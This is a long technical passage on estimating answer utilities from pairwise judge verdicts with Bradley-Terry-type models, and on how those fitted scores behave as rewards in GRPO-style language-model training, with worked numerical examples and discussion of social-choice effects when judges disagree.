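The algorithm can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) rearranges the same equations into a different update, which took about 12 rounds instead of 1,270 on simulated data with 1,000 players. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also favours Newman's version. Small groups are usually quick to fit by any method, but on observations of dominance among 15 wolves, the older algorithm needed about 2,400 rounds and Newman's needed 145.

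Hunter's guarantee that the algorithm converges depends on the condition for a finite fit given earlier, which L. R. Ford published in 1957. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, the condition requires a path of arrows from every answer to every other. Suppose instead that the answers split into two sets and one set won every comparison with the other. Doubling the strength of every answer in the winning set makes those wins more probable and leaves the probabilities within each set unchanged. Every further doubling improves the fit again, so no finite strengths fit best. If the judge never compared the two sets, the distance between them is undetermined.

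Estimates can be infinite even when every answer has a win and a loss. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give an example with four teams in which *a* and *b* each beat the other once, *c* and *d* do the same, and *a* beats *c* once. The fit puts *a* and *b* infinitely far above *c* and *d* because of that one game between *a* and *c*. Butler and Whelan add that when a fitting routine reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is an infinite estimate.

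### Three answers and 45 verdicts

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three answers 15 times. A beats B by 10 to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and A beats C by 12 to 3. The first two results each give odds of two to one, so under Bradley-Terry the odds of A over C should be four to one, which matches the 12 to 3 result. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce all three results, so with C as the zero point the utilities are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

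The totals are 22 wins for A, 15 for B and 8 for C. If the algorithm starts from equal strengths, each answer has 15 expected wins, and the first update gives strengths in the ratio 2.75 : 1.88 : 1. The next two updates give 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 and 3.76 : 2.03 : 1, and the ratios converge to 4 : 2 : 1.

Thurstone's Case V fits almost as well. A win rate of two thirds corresponds to a distance of 0.43 standard deviations of the difference. Two such distances add up to 0.86, which predicts that A beats C with probability 0.805. The observed rate is 0.80, which differs from the prediction by less than a tenth of a win over 15 comparisons.

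### One verdict per pair

If the judge compares each pair once, and A beats B and C while B beats C, the three verdicts form a perfect order. Ford's condition then fails, and the estimated distances go to infinity. In Hunter's algorithm, C's strength drops to zero at the first update because C has no wins, and code that then takes its logarithm will return minus infinity.

The only other possible outcome is a cycle. Ford's condition then holds, but every answer has one win, so all the utilities are equal, as with the three poems earlier. Plain maximum likelihood can therefore never return utilities that are both finite and different from one another from three single verdicts.

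If the judge's true probabilities follow from the 4 : 2 : 1 strengths, the verdicts give the correct order only 36% of the time. They form a cycle 18% of the time and a wrong order the rest of the time. A beats both other answers in 53% of cases.

### Penalties and priors

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood, usually (λ/2)∑*u*ᵢ², which grows as the utilities move away from zero. In Bayesian terms, this gives each utility a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

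Newman prefers a different starting assumption, that an answer's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving every answer one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against the same opponent, whose utility is zero, so Ford's condition always holds.

For both data sets above, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to C under all these methods. The table gives that distance.

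| Method | One verdict per pair, perfect order | 15 verdicts per pair |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | infinite | 0.69 |
| λ = 0.01 | 3.39 | 0.69 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.68 |
| λ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| One imaginary win and loss | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The choice of λ hardly matters with 45 verdicts, but with three, the penalty almost entirely determines the distance between the utilities. At λ = 1 the two data sets give nearly the same utilities, although one has fifteen times as many verdicts.

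General requirements on the prior don't determine how strong the penalty should be. In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) asks that a prior treat all items alike, treat winning and losing symmetrically, have a total probability of one, and stay the same for the remaining items when one is removed. Independent normal distributions on the utilities meet all four requirements, and so does a family of logistic-type distributions that includes Newman's. Both families allow any width, and the width sets the strength of the penalty.

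The Stanford slides recommend choosing the λ whose fit best predicts held-out verdicts. A single group has too few verdicts for that, but a developer could pool thousands of groups and choose one λ for all of them. A very small λ also brings back the computing problem. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior gets flatter. Code that stops after a fixed number of rounds may then return utilities that depend on when it stopped.

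### When the fit only repeats the win counts

Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their number of wins when the judge compares every pair equally often. Suppose answer *i* has a higher fitted utility than answer *k*. Then *i* is more likely than *k* to beat any third answer, and *i* is also favoured to beat *k*. Since every pair is compared equally often, *i* has more expected wins. Expected and actual wins are equal at the maximum of the likelihood, so *i* also has more actual wins. This still holds with a penalty of the form above, because each answer's actual wins then equal its expected wins plus λ*u*ᵢ, and both terms increase with utility.

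For a given set of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit also doesn't depend on which answers beat which, as long as each answer's number of wins stays the same. For example, if three verdicts form a cycle, reversing all of them changes neither the win totals nor the fit. Hamilton and colleagues describe a converse result from 1963 by Bühlmann and Huber. If each verdict's probability depends only on the two answers' strengths, and the win totals contain all the information about those strengths, the model has to be Bradley-Terry.

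Thurstone's model can assign different utilities to two answers with equal win totals, because it gives extra weight to surprising results between answers whose utilities are far apart. In a group of eight answers with one or two verdicts per pair, those results are the verdicts most likely to be mistakes.

With a complete schedule, the fit changes only the spacing between answers, and often not by much. In the 45-verdict example, the win totals of 22, 15 and 8 are evenly spaced, and so are the utilities. For the goldfish poems, which had 5, 4, 2 and 1 wins, the middle gap is twice the outer gaps in wins and 1.8 times in utilities. The spacing changes more when one answer wins nearly all its comparisons. Suppose A beats B and C 14 times out of 15 each, and B beats C 10 times out of 15. The gap between A and B is then 3.4 times the gap between B and C in wins, and 3.9 times in utilities. If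 A had also won the two comparisons it lost, only the penalty would keep the utility gap finite.

A developer who compares all pairs could therefore use win rates instead of the model and get the same ranking. The fit adds a logistic stretching of the extremes, which is only as trustworthy as the assumed noise curve and the chosen penalty.

### Schedules that favour some answers

The fit can rank answers differently from their win counts when they face different opponents. Suppose the judge compares four answers in a chain, judging each adjacent pair six times. A beats B by 5 to 1, B beats C by 4 to 2, and C beats D by 5 to 1. B and C each had 12 comparisons, of which B won five and C won seven. But five of C's wins came against D, the weakest answer, and five of B's losses came against A, the strongest. Bradley-Terry reproduces all three results with utilities of 1.96 for A, 0.35 for B,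 −0.35 for C and −1.96 for D, which puts B above C, in agreement with their direct comparisons.

A penalty can undo this correction. With λ = 1, the gap between B and C shrinks from 0.69 to 0.08, and C moves ahead of B when λ is above about 1.44. A strong penalty pulls the utilities towards a plain count of wins minus losses because it penalizes large differences between opponents. A value of λ that is harmless on a complete schedule may be too large on a sparse one.

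As a bounded score, Butler and Whelan suggest the share of wins the fitted model predicts for an answer if it met every other answer equally often. This share adjusts for the opponents the answer faced and stays between 0 and 1 even when some utilities are infinite. It equals the observed win rate when every pair has been compared equally often.

### Ties, position and strength of preference

When a judge calls two answers equal, the simplest approach is to count the tie as half a win for each. Butler and Whelan note that this breaks the model's assumption that each comparison has only two outcomes, but can work well when the aim is only to estimate strengths. Counting ties this way also helps keep the estimates finite, because each answer gets part of a win against the other.

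Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. In the 1967 model of Rao and Kupper, the judge sees the utility gap with some noise and declares a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold. In Davidson's model of 1970, the probabilities of a win for *i*, a win for *j* and a tie are in the ratio

$$v_i : v_j : \nu\sqrt{v_i v_j}$$

where ν sets how common ties are. A tie is most likely when the answers are equally good.

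The way ties are treated affects the fitted distances between answers. Suppose A beats B eight times, loses three times and ties four times. Counting each tie as half a win gives 10 to 5 and a utility gap of 0.69. Rao and Kupper's model gives 0.76, and Davidson's gives 0.98 because its odds of a win against a loss don't depend on the ties. When every pair is compared equally often, however, Davidson's model ranks answers by wins plus half of ties, as counting half-wins does. In one of Butler and Whelan's examples, a team with one win, two losses and five ties ranks above a team with two wins, four losses and two ties.

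Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested both extensions on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. With a single parameter for ties, the models' errors on tied outcomes exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary between chatbots cut those errors about a hundredfold. Estimating that variation takes far more data than a training group has, so counting ties as half-wins is a reasonable default for groups, provided nobody relies much on the distances between scores.

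The model can also account for position bias by multiplying the strength of whichever answer comes first by a constant γ. On small data sets, adding this parameter can make some gaps between strengths impossible to estimate. Butler and Whelan refit the five games from their four-team example with a home advantage, the sporting equivalent of appearing first. The home team won four of the five, and the new model gives every observed result a fitted probability of 1. The estimated home advantage is infinite, and the gaps between *a* and *b* and between *c* and *d*, which were zero before, can now take any finite value without changing the fit. If only the ranking matters, showing each pair in both orders avoids the need for γ. A developer who also wants the distances could estimate γ once from many groups.

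Some judges also report how strong a preference is. Hunter points out that the algorithm accepts fractional win counts, so a developer can multiply each verdict by a weight. Wu and colleagues do this for their software-repair agents. A weight of three has the same effect as three identical verdicts. If A beats B strongly in one order and loses slightly in the other, equal weights would give them the same score, but weights of three and one put A 1.10 above B.

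Weights of this kind express how much evidence there is, not how far apart the answers are. If A beats B once and there is no penalty, the gap is infinite whether the weight is one or three. With λ = 1, the gap is 0.67 for a weight of one and 1.29 for a weight of three, so it depends on both the penalty and the weight. The developer can instead split each verdict according to a win probability. A slight preference might count as 0.6 of a win for one answer and 0.4 for the other, and a strong preference as 0.95 and 0.05. For a pair on its own, these splits give gaps of 0.41 and 2.94. The gaps are finite without a penalty, but the developer has to decide what probability "slight" stands for, or measure it by asking the judge repeatedly.

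### How large the errors are

The curvature of the log-likelihood shows roughly how precise the estimates are. A verdict on a pair with win probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the information about that pair's gap. An even contest adds 0.25, while one that goes the same way 95% of the time adds less than 0.05. If *N* verdicts cover all pairs of *m* answers evenly, and the answers are close in quality, the standard error of the difference between two utilities is about

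$$2\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{N}}$$

For eight answers and one verdict per pair, *N* is 28 and the standard error is 1, which is larger than the 0.69 gap that corresponds to odds of two to one. Judging each pair four times halves the error but requires 112 verdicts. The errors are larger when the answers differ widely in quality, because more of the comparisons are one-sided. Even in the three-answer example with 45 verdicts, the standard error of the gap between A and B is 0.46, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.6.

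These approximations are rough for so few verdicts, but the probability of ranking two answers correctly can be calculated exactly. Take eight answers, six of them equally good, one better than those six by 0.35 and one worse by 0.35. A single direct comparison of the best and worst answers would be wrong 33% of the time. With one verdict per pair across the whole group, the win totals put the best above the worst 68% of the time, tie them 15% of the time and reverse them 17% of the time, so the indirect evidence from the other answers helps modestly. With four independent verdicts per pair, the order is correct about 90% of the time. A model judge's verdicts may not be independent, because it can repeat the same mistake each time it reads the same pair.

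*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves bounds on this error for a class of models that includes both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V. With a suitable choice of pairs, the worst-case squared error, summed over *d* items, grows in proportion to *d*²/*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate, and no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The error per answer therefore depends mainly on how many comparisons each answer is in. Enlarging a group doesn't help by itself. Going from eight answers to 16 with one verdict per pair raises the number of verdicts from 28 to 120, and it lowers the standard error from 1 to about 0.7 only because each answer is now in 15 comparisons instead of seven.

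The theorem can't be used to calculate the error in a group of eight answers, because its constants have no stated values. It also assumes a known limit on how far apart the utilities can be, and Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows without bound if that limit is removed. Much of the recent theory that Fang and colleagues survey covers the case where the number of items tends to infinity and each item is compared with more and more others. Its guarantees that the error shrinks to zero don't apply to a group whose answers have seven comparisons each.

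Shah and colleagues also compare pairwise verdicts with noisy numerical ratings. The error shrinks at the same rate for both, even though a rating carries more information than a yes or no. Which is better depends on how noisy a single rating is compared with a single verdict, so the case for comparisons rests on measurements of actual judges.

### Choosing pairs on a budget

When the judge can't compare every pair, the same theory can be used to choose which pairs to compare. Shah and colleagues treat the answers as points in a network and the comparisons as links between them. Their upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the network's *spectral gap*, which is large when every part of the network has many links to the rest. Comparing all pairs equally often gives the largest possible gap for a given number of verdicts.

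For eight answers and the same total number of verdicts, the bound for a ring is nearly four times the bound for a complete schedule, but the actual penalty is smaller. If all answers are close in quality, the curvature calculation gives a ring 1.7 times the average squared error of a complete schedule, and comparing every answer with one pivot gives 1.75 times. With 16 answers, the ring's ratio rises to 3.0, because distant answers are connected only through many intermediate comparisons, while the pivot's rises only to 1.9. However, if the pivot is far better or worse than the rest, almost every comparison is one-sided and adds little information.

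Both schedules include too few comparisons for a plain Bradley-Terry fit if each comparison yields only a single winner. With a pivot, the fit only separates the answers that beat the pivot from those that lost to it. Around a ring, Ford's condition holds only if every answer beats the next one all the way round, and then all the utilities are equal. The Nemotron 3 Nano recipe avoids this problem by averaging its judge's scores instead of fitting a model to wins and losses.

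A schedule can also adapt as verdicts arrive, usually by pairing answers that seem close in quality so far, since close comparisons are the most informative. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) simulated six procedures on sets of 8, 16 and 32 items, with 10% to 40% of verdicts flipped at random. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs, and sometimes worse. A Bayesian method that picks the most informative comparisons gave the most robust scores. Their own method, Sort-MST, produced the best rankings. It links items with similar Elo scores into a network that includes every item. When verdicts were very noisy, simpler methods such as Sort-MST and Swiss tournaments, which pair items with similar records, could beat the Bayesian method.

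These simulations allowed up to 15 full rounds of all pairs, or 420 verdicts for eight items, so their results are less informative about a group with only 28 verdicts. Adaptive schedules also require waiting for one batch of verdicts before choosing the next pairs to compare. For a group of eight, judging all 28 pairs at once is simpler, and the Bradley-Terry ranking then matches the ranking by win counts, whatever the size of the penalty.

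## What theory says about optimising a fitted utility

In the three-answer example, the utilities fitted to 45 verdicts were 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. (Code that uses *K* − 1 instead of *K* in the standard deviation gives 1, 0 and −1.) Because GRPO removes the zero point and the unit of the scale, the update depends only on the order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

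With three answers, the relative sizes of the advantages depend only on where the middle answer falls between the other two, and fitting a model may change that position very little. In the earlier example where A won 14 of its 15 comparisons with each rival, the fitted utilities give advantages of 1.39, −0.46 and −0.93, while the win counts give 1.38, −0.42 and −0.96.

### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting the group's mean removes the unknown constant in each prompt's scores, whereas PPO has to learn it with a second network, the value network. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that this constant can change PPO's updates. Suppose two reward models give the same gaps between poems, but the second scores every poem ten points higher. If PPO starts with the same value network in both cases, its first updates differ, because under the second reward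 model even the worst poem appears about ten points better than predicted.

The extra ten points do limited harm. They cancel on average over all the answers the policy could give, because the answers' probabilities sum to one and can't all rise. But each update uses only a few sampled answers, so the points don't cancel completely, and they add noise until the value network has learned them.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative, P3O, which samples two answers to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards. In a test on requests for help, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57% of the time. This result doesn't show how much the constant matters, because P3O also drops the value network and assigns credit to whole answers instead of single tokens.

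GRPO centres each answer's reward by subtracting the group's mean reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is the same as subtracting the mean reward of the other answers, apart from a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. Centring reduces noise without changing what the policy learns to maximise, but dividing by the group's standard deviation does change it.

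### Dividing by the standard deviation

As with the poems, shrinking all the gaps by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. Utilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0 would again give 1.22, 0 and −1.22, although the judge would prefer A to C only 52.5% of the time.

This is a problem because the fitted gaps contain errors. Suppose the three answers are equally good and the judge compares each pair 15 times. Chance alone makes the win totals unequal in about 98% of such groups, and the division then scales these chance differences up to the size of real ones. With one verdict per pair, three quarters of such groups produce a perfect order, with advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Changing the penalty λ doesn't help in these groups, because the utilities stay evenly spaced and the advantages don't change.

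*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training language-model agents, proves a general version of this. After the division, the lowest possible error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, all else equal. Utilities 0.05 apart have about 1/190 of the variance of utilities 0.69 apart.

Without the division, the advantages are 0.69, 0 and −0.69 in the clear group and 0.05, 0 and −0.05 in the close one, so the close group has about a fourteenth as much influence as the clear one. Sampling error still affects the advantages. For three equally good answers with 15 verdicts per pair, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.24, compared with 0.57 in the original example. The size of the updates depends on the penalty λ as well as the judge's noise.

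Most research on this step concerns tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls its effect a "question-level difficulty bias", because the division gives some questions more weight than others. Bay and Yearick work out the weights exactly. If *k* of *K* answers are right, the standard deviation is

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(K-k)}}{K}$$

and the update pushes the policy from the wrong answers towards the right ones with a strength of *s* if GRPO divides and *s*² if it doesn't. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the division as giving nearly decided prompts the most weight, which is true only of individual advantages. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong, the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65, but the update as a whole is still only two thirds as strong as in an evenly split group. Without the division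 it would be 44% as strong.

The extra weight can be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, the hardest quarter averaged a 99% success rate with the division and 88% without it. The simulated policy had a separate parameter for every prompt, so learning one prompt could not interfere with learning another.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, make a broader case for dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. They prove that when these rewards vary little, the prompt's objective has low curvature, so it is safe to take the larger step that the division produces. Under their assumptions, including that each prompt has one right answer and that prompts don't interfere with one another, the division guarantees faster convergence when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. On mathematics problems, it improved a 1.5-billion-parameter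 model but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that leaving out the division raised scores by 0.06 on average for an 8-billion-parameter model learning to express its uncertainty accurately.

These results are a weak guide to fitted utilities. Ge and colleagues' theorems assume exact gradients, so they leave out the sampling error that makes dividing by the standard deviation risky. Right-or-wrong rewards also limit how much the division can magnify differences, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33, and dividing by that at most triples the rewards. But fitted utilities 0.05 apart have a standard deviation of 0.04, and dividing by that multiplies them by about 24.

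### Why the training reward stays flat

If a developer trains on win rates within a group of answers, and each answer takes part in the same number of comparisons, the average reward stays at exactly one half throughout training, because every comparison adds one win and one loss.

The average win rate can differ from one half if some answers have more comparisons than others, but it doesn't measure quality. If seven answers meet only a pivot and all beat it, the eight win rates average 0.875, which shows only that the pivot was the worst of the eight. *Tournament-GRPO* gives a similar warning about its tournament rewards, because the answers being compared change as the policy changes. The paper uses the reward curve only to check that the calculation is behaving normally, and measures progress on a separate benchmark. Progress can also be measured by comparing the trained policy's answers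 with those of a fixed earlier model. Wu, Zhu and colleagues made this comparison for P3O, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the starting model's 69% of the time.

An answer's reward also changes as its opponents change. Suppose A and B, with utilities of 1.39 and 0.69, appear early in training among answers with utilities of −3. A beats these answers 98.8% of the time and B beats them 97.6% of the time. Later, when typical answers are as good as B, A wins 67% of the time and B wins 50%. The difference between their rewards has grown from about 1 percentage point to 17, although A and B haven't changed. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the utility gap stays at 0.69 throughout, but the advantages still change because the group's mean and standard deviation change.

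If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. In the example of the three poems, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A policy that mostly writes A gets high rewards for the occasional C and learns to write it more often. Once C is common, B wins most of its comparisons, so the policy can shift to B and then, for the same reason, back to A. Fitting a utility scale to each group doesn't prevent this, because each fit covers only the answers in that group.

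### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, study the policies at which GRPO would stop changing. They ignore clipping and assume that training can adjust the probability of each answer to each prompt freely. For an answer *y*, let *a*(*y*) be its expected advantage in a group whose other members come from the current policy π. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so their condition for any answer that the policy still gives simplifies to

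$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the KL penalty. An answer whose expected advantage is half of β is twice as likely as under the reference model. No answer's expected advantage can reach β, because the policy would keep making that answer more common, and as it spreads through the groups its advantage over the others falls.

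The usual objective for training on human feedback, expected reward minus a KL penalty, leads to a different formula, in which π(*y*) is proportional to π_ref(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/β). Vojnovic and Yun trace the difference to GRPO's standardised reward and to its penalty, whose standard implementation pushes the policy in the same direction as the reverse KL divergence. The reverse divergence averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's, so it mainly discourages the policy from assigning low probability to answers the reference model is likely to produce.

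The simplest case is a group of two answers. The standard deviation of two rewards is half the gap between them, so the winner's advantage is always 1 and the loser's is always −1, however large the gap. The policy then maximises an answer's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, as in Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the reference model gives the better one 10% of the time. Suppose also that β is 0.04, the default in a popular training library according to Vojnovic and Yun. If a single verdict decides each group and the judge prefers the better answer 52% of the time, their formula gives that answer a final probability of 32%. The probability rises to 82% if the judge prefers it 60% of the time, and to 96% if the judge always prefers it.

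More verdicts can make the policy more extreme. Suppose the judge still prefers the better answer only 52% of the time, and a majority of 101 verdicts decides each group. The better answer now wins about 66% of the groups, and its final probability rises from 32% to 89%. The extra verdicts make the winner more certain, but the policy still gets no information about how slight the preference is.

In very large groups, the division amounts to multiplying β by the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy. As the policy concentrates on one answer, the rewards vary less and the penalty weakens. With two answers and β at 0.04, Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives the better one a final probability of at least 99.8%, however small the gap in reward between them. If developers drop the division and also use the ordinary KL divergence, they are optimising the usual objective again, and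 the size of the gap matters. A gap of 0.05 then raises the better answer's probability from 10% to 28%, while a gap of 0.69 makes that answer almost certain.

Real training usually stops long before it reaches these end points. A policy also can't set each probability separately, because it has to learn behaviours that affect many prompts at once. The analysis shows the direction in which the division shifts the policy, but it isn't enough to predict the policy after a few hundred updates.

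### When preferences are nearly certain

Without the division, the unbounded Bradley-Terry scale causes a different problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a general objective that rewards an answer *y* with

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\left[\Psi\big(P(y \text{ beats } y')\big)\right]$$

where μ is a fixed source of rival answers and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The objective also includes a KL penalty. If Ψ is the logarithm of the odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the reward is the answer's utility minus a constant, so this is the usual objective.

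Log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. If the judge always prefers one answer to another, the gap between their rewards is infinite, and the best policy never gives the worse answer, whatever the weight of the KL penalty. A small sample can also make an uncertain preference look certain. An answer that wins 80% of the time has about a 51% chance of winning three comparisons in a row.

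Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that training with a separate reward model suffers less from this because the reward network doesn't fit the data perfectly, which keeps its scores finite. They expect direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on chosen and rejected answers without a reward model, to suffer more. When developers fit a scale to each group, the penalty λ keeps the scores finite, so without the division it also partly determines how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy.

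The division keeps A's advantage bounded, however large its lead. If A's utility grows while those of B and C stay fixed, the advantages approach 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. As the advantages of B and C converge, the update loses the judge's information about the difference between them.

The proposed remedy is to use the win probability itself, setting Ψ(*p*) = *p*. An answer's reward is then its probability of beating a rival drawn from μ, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two answers, the reference model and μ each choose both equally often, and the judge always prefers the first. If a comparison between identical answers counts as half a win, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy gives the first answer 62% of the time, whereas the best policy under the Bradley-Terry version gives it every time.

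A win rate within a group estimates nearly the same quantity, except that the competing responses come from the current policy instead of a fixed source. This is a theoretical reason to train on win rates directly. However, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the benefit, because win rates of 0.51 and 0.49 then give the same advantages as win rates of 1 and 0.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also turn their objective into a method for training directly on pairs, called IPO. It aims to increase the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a fixed amount relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this can leave a pair in the wrong order. If the worse answer is five times as likely as the better one under the reference model and the fixed amount is 1, it is still 1.8 times as likely under a policy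 that fits the target perfectly. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both answers could become far less likely than under the reference model without changing the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small illustrative problems, so their evidence for a bounded reward is mainly theoretical.

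### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Sun and colleagues argued that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough for picking the best of many samples, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it can be far from enough for training a policy. If a reward model gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce, the expected reward barely changes when the policy changes, so each update is tiny, and the updates can't quickly grow larger. The time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold.

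For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly in training, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises the true reward quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

To test this on language models, they treated the scores of an existing reward model as the true reward and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. One training reward kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores together, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.11. Another came from a reward model that ranked only 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate one. For the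 first couple of epochs, training on some inaccurate reward models even worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from a few rewards, including one built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. The inaccurate models' advantage was temporary, since their gains in true reward levelled off sooner and could reverse.

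A second experiment used several policies and four public reward models. The best reward model depended on the policy, because a model that separates one policy's answers clearly may score another's almost equally. The least accurate of the four produced the highest variance and the largest gain in its own reward, but not the highest true reward.

Razin and colleagues' main runs used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the mean of the other answers' rewards from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If a reward is accurate but all its differences are shrunk by the same factor, dividing cancels the shrinkage and leaves the advantages unchanged. That is a good reason to divide when small differences are real. On a fitted scale, small differences may come from too few verdicts, and dividing then amplifies the judge's noise.

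## What one scale does to judges who disagree

People often disagree because they want different things, but the analysis so far has mostly assumed that their verdicts vary by chance around one set of utilities. Developers usually pool the verdicts and fit a single scale to them. The fit then works like an election, so researchers have begun to analyse it with social choice theory, which studies how voting rules turn many people's preferences into one decision.

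### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of judges put A above B by 2 units and 40% put B above A by 4. Each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, so a member of the majority picks A 88% of the time and a member of the minority picks it 2% of the time. If a randomly chosen judge compares the two answers, the chance that A wins is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.54$$

A Bradley-Terry fit to many such verdicts puts A above B by 0.14, but B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. A policy trained on the fitted utilities would learn to favour A. Collecting more verdicts would not correct this, because it would only make the estimate of 0.54 more precise.

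The minority loses because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. A judge with a gap of 4 in B's favor already picks B 98% of the time, so a stronger preference can hardly add any wins. If the minority's gap were 400 instead of 4, A would still win 53% of the pooled comparisons.

Noisier judges would have produced the better result. If the extra noise shrank every gap to less than about two thirds of its size, the pooled verdicts would favour B. The curve is nearly straight for small gaps, so an option's win rate with each judge rises roughly in line with the gap, and its average win rate follows its average utility.

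Saying that B is better assumes that one unit represents the same amount of utility for every judge. But the unit depends on how noisy a judge's choices are, so a gap of 4 could mean that the minority cares more or only that it reads more carefully. Work on average utility usually avoids this ambiguity by assuming that all judges are equally noisy.

### Pooled verdicts as votes

With three or more answers, the fit follows a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled verdicts ranks answers by Borda count, which here means their average chance of beating another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited verdicts, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a utility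 for each answer that can take any value. It rests on the same fact as the earlier result about win totals, which holds for one judge or many.

Suppose three judges rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and none of them makes mistakes. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 0.7. The fit therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. This may be a reasonable compromise, since every judge ranks B first or second while two rank A last. But B's lead depends on including C, since A would win if the judges compared only A and B.

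The Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three judges who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 0.4 and A comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when judges make no mistakes, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in the judges' rankings. A judge who considers an answer vital and one who finds it only slightly better than the rest both rank it first, so the count can't distinguish them. Their hypothetical example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. A few users need that information badly, but an assistant trained on the fitted scale learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that giving the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be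 dangerous.

Judges can also disagree because they answered different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a verdict but isn't an input to the reward model. They studied a data set from Anthropic in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was more harmless. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at predicting which answers people found helpful.

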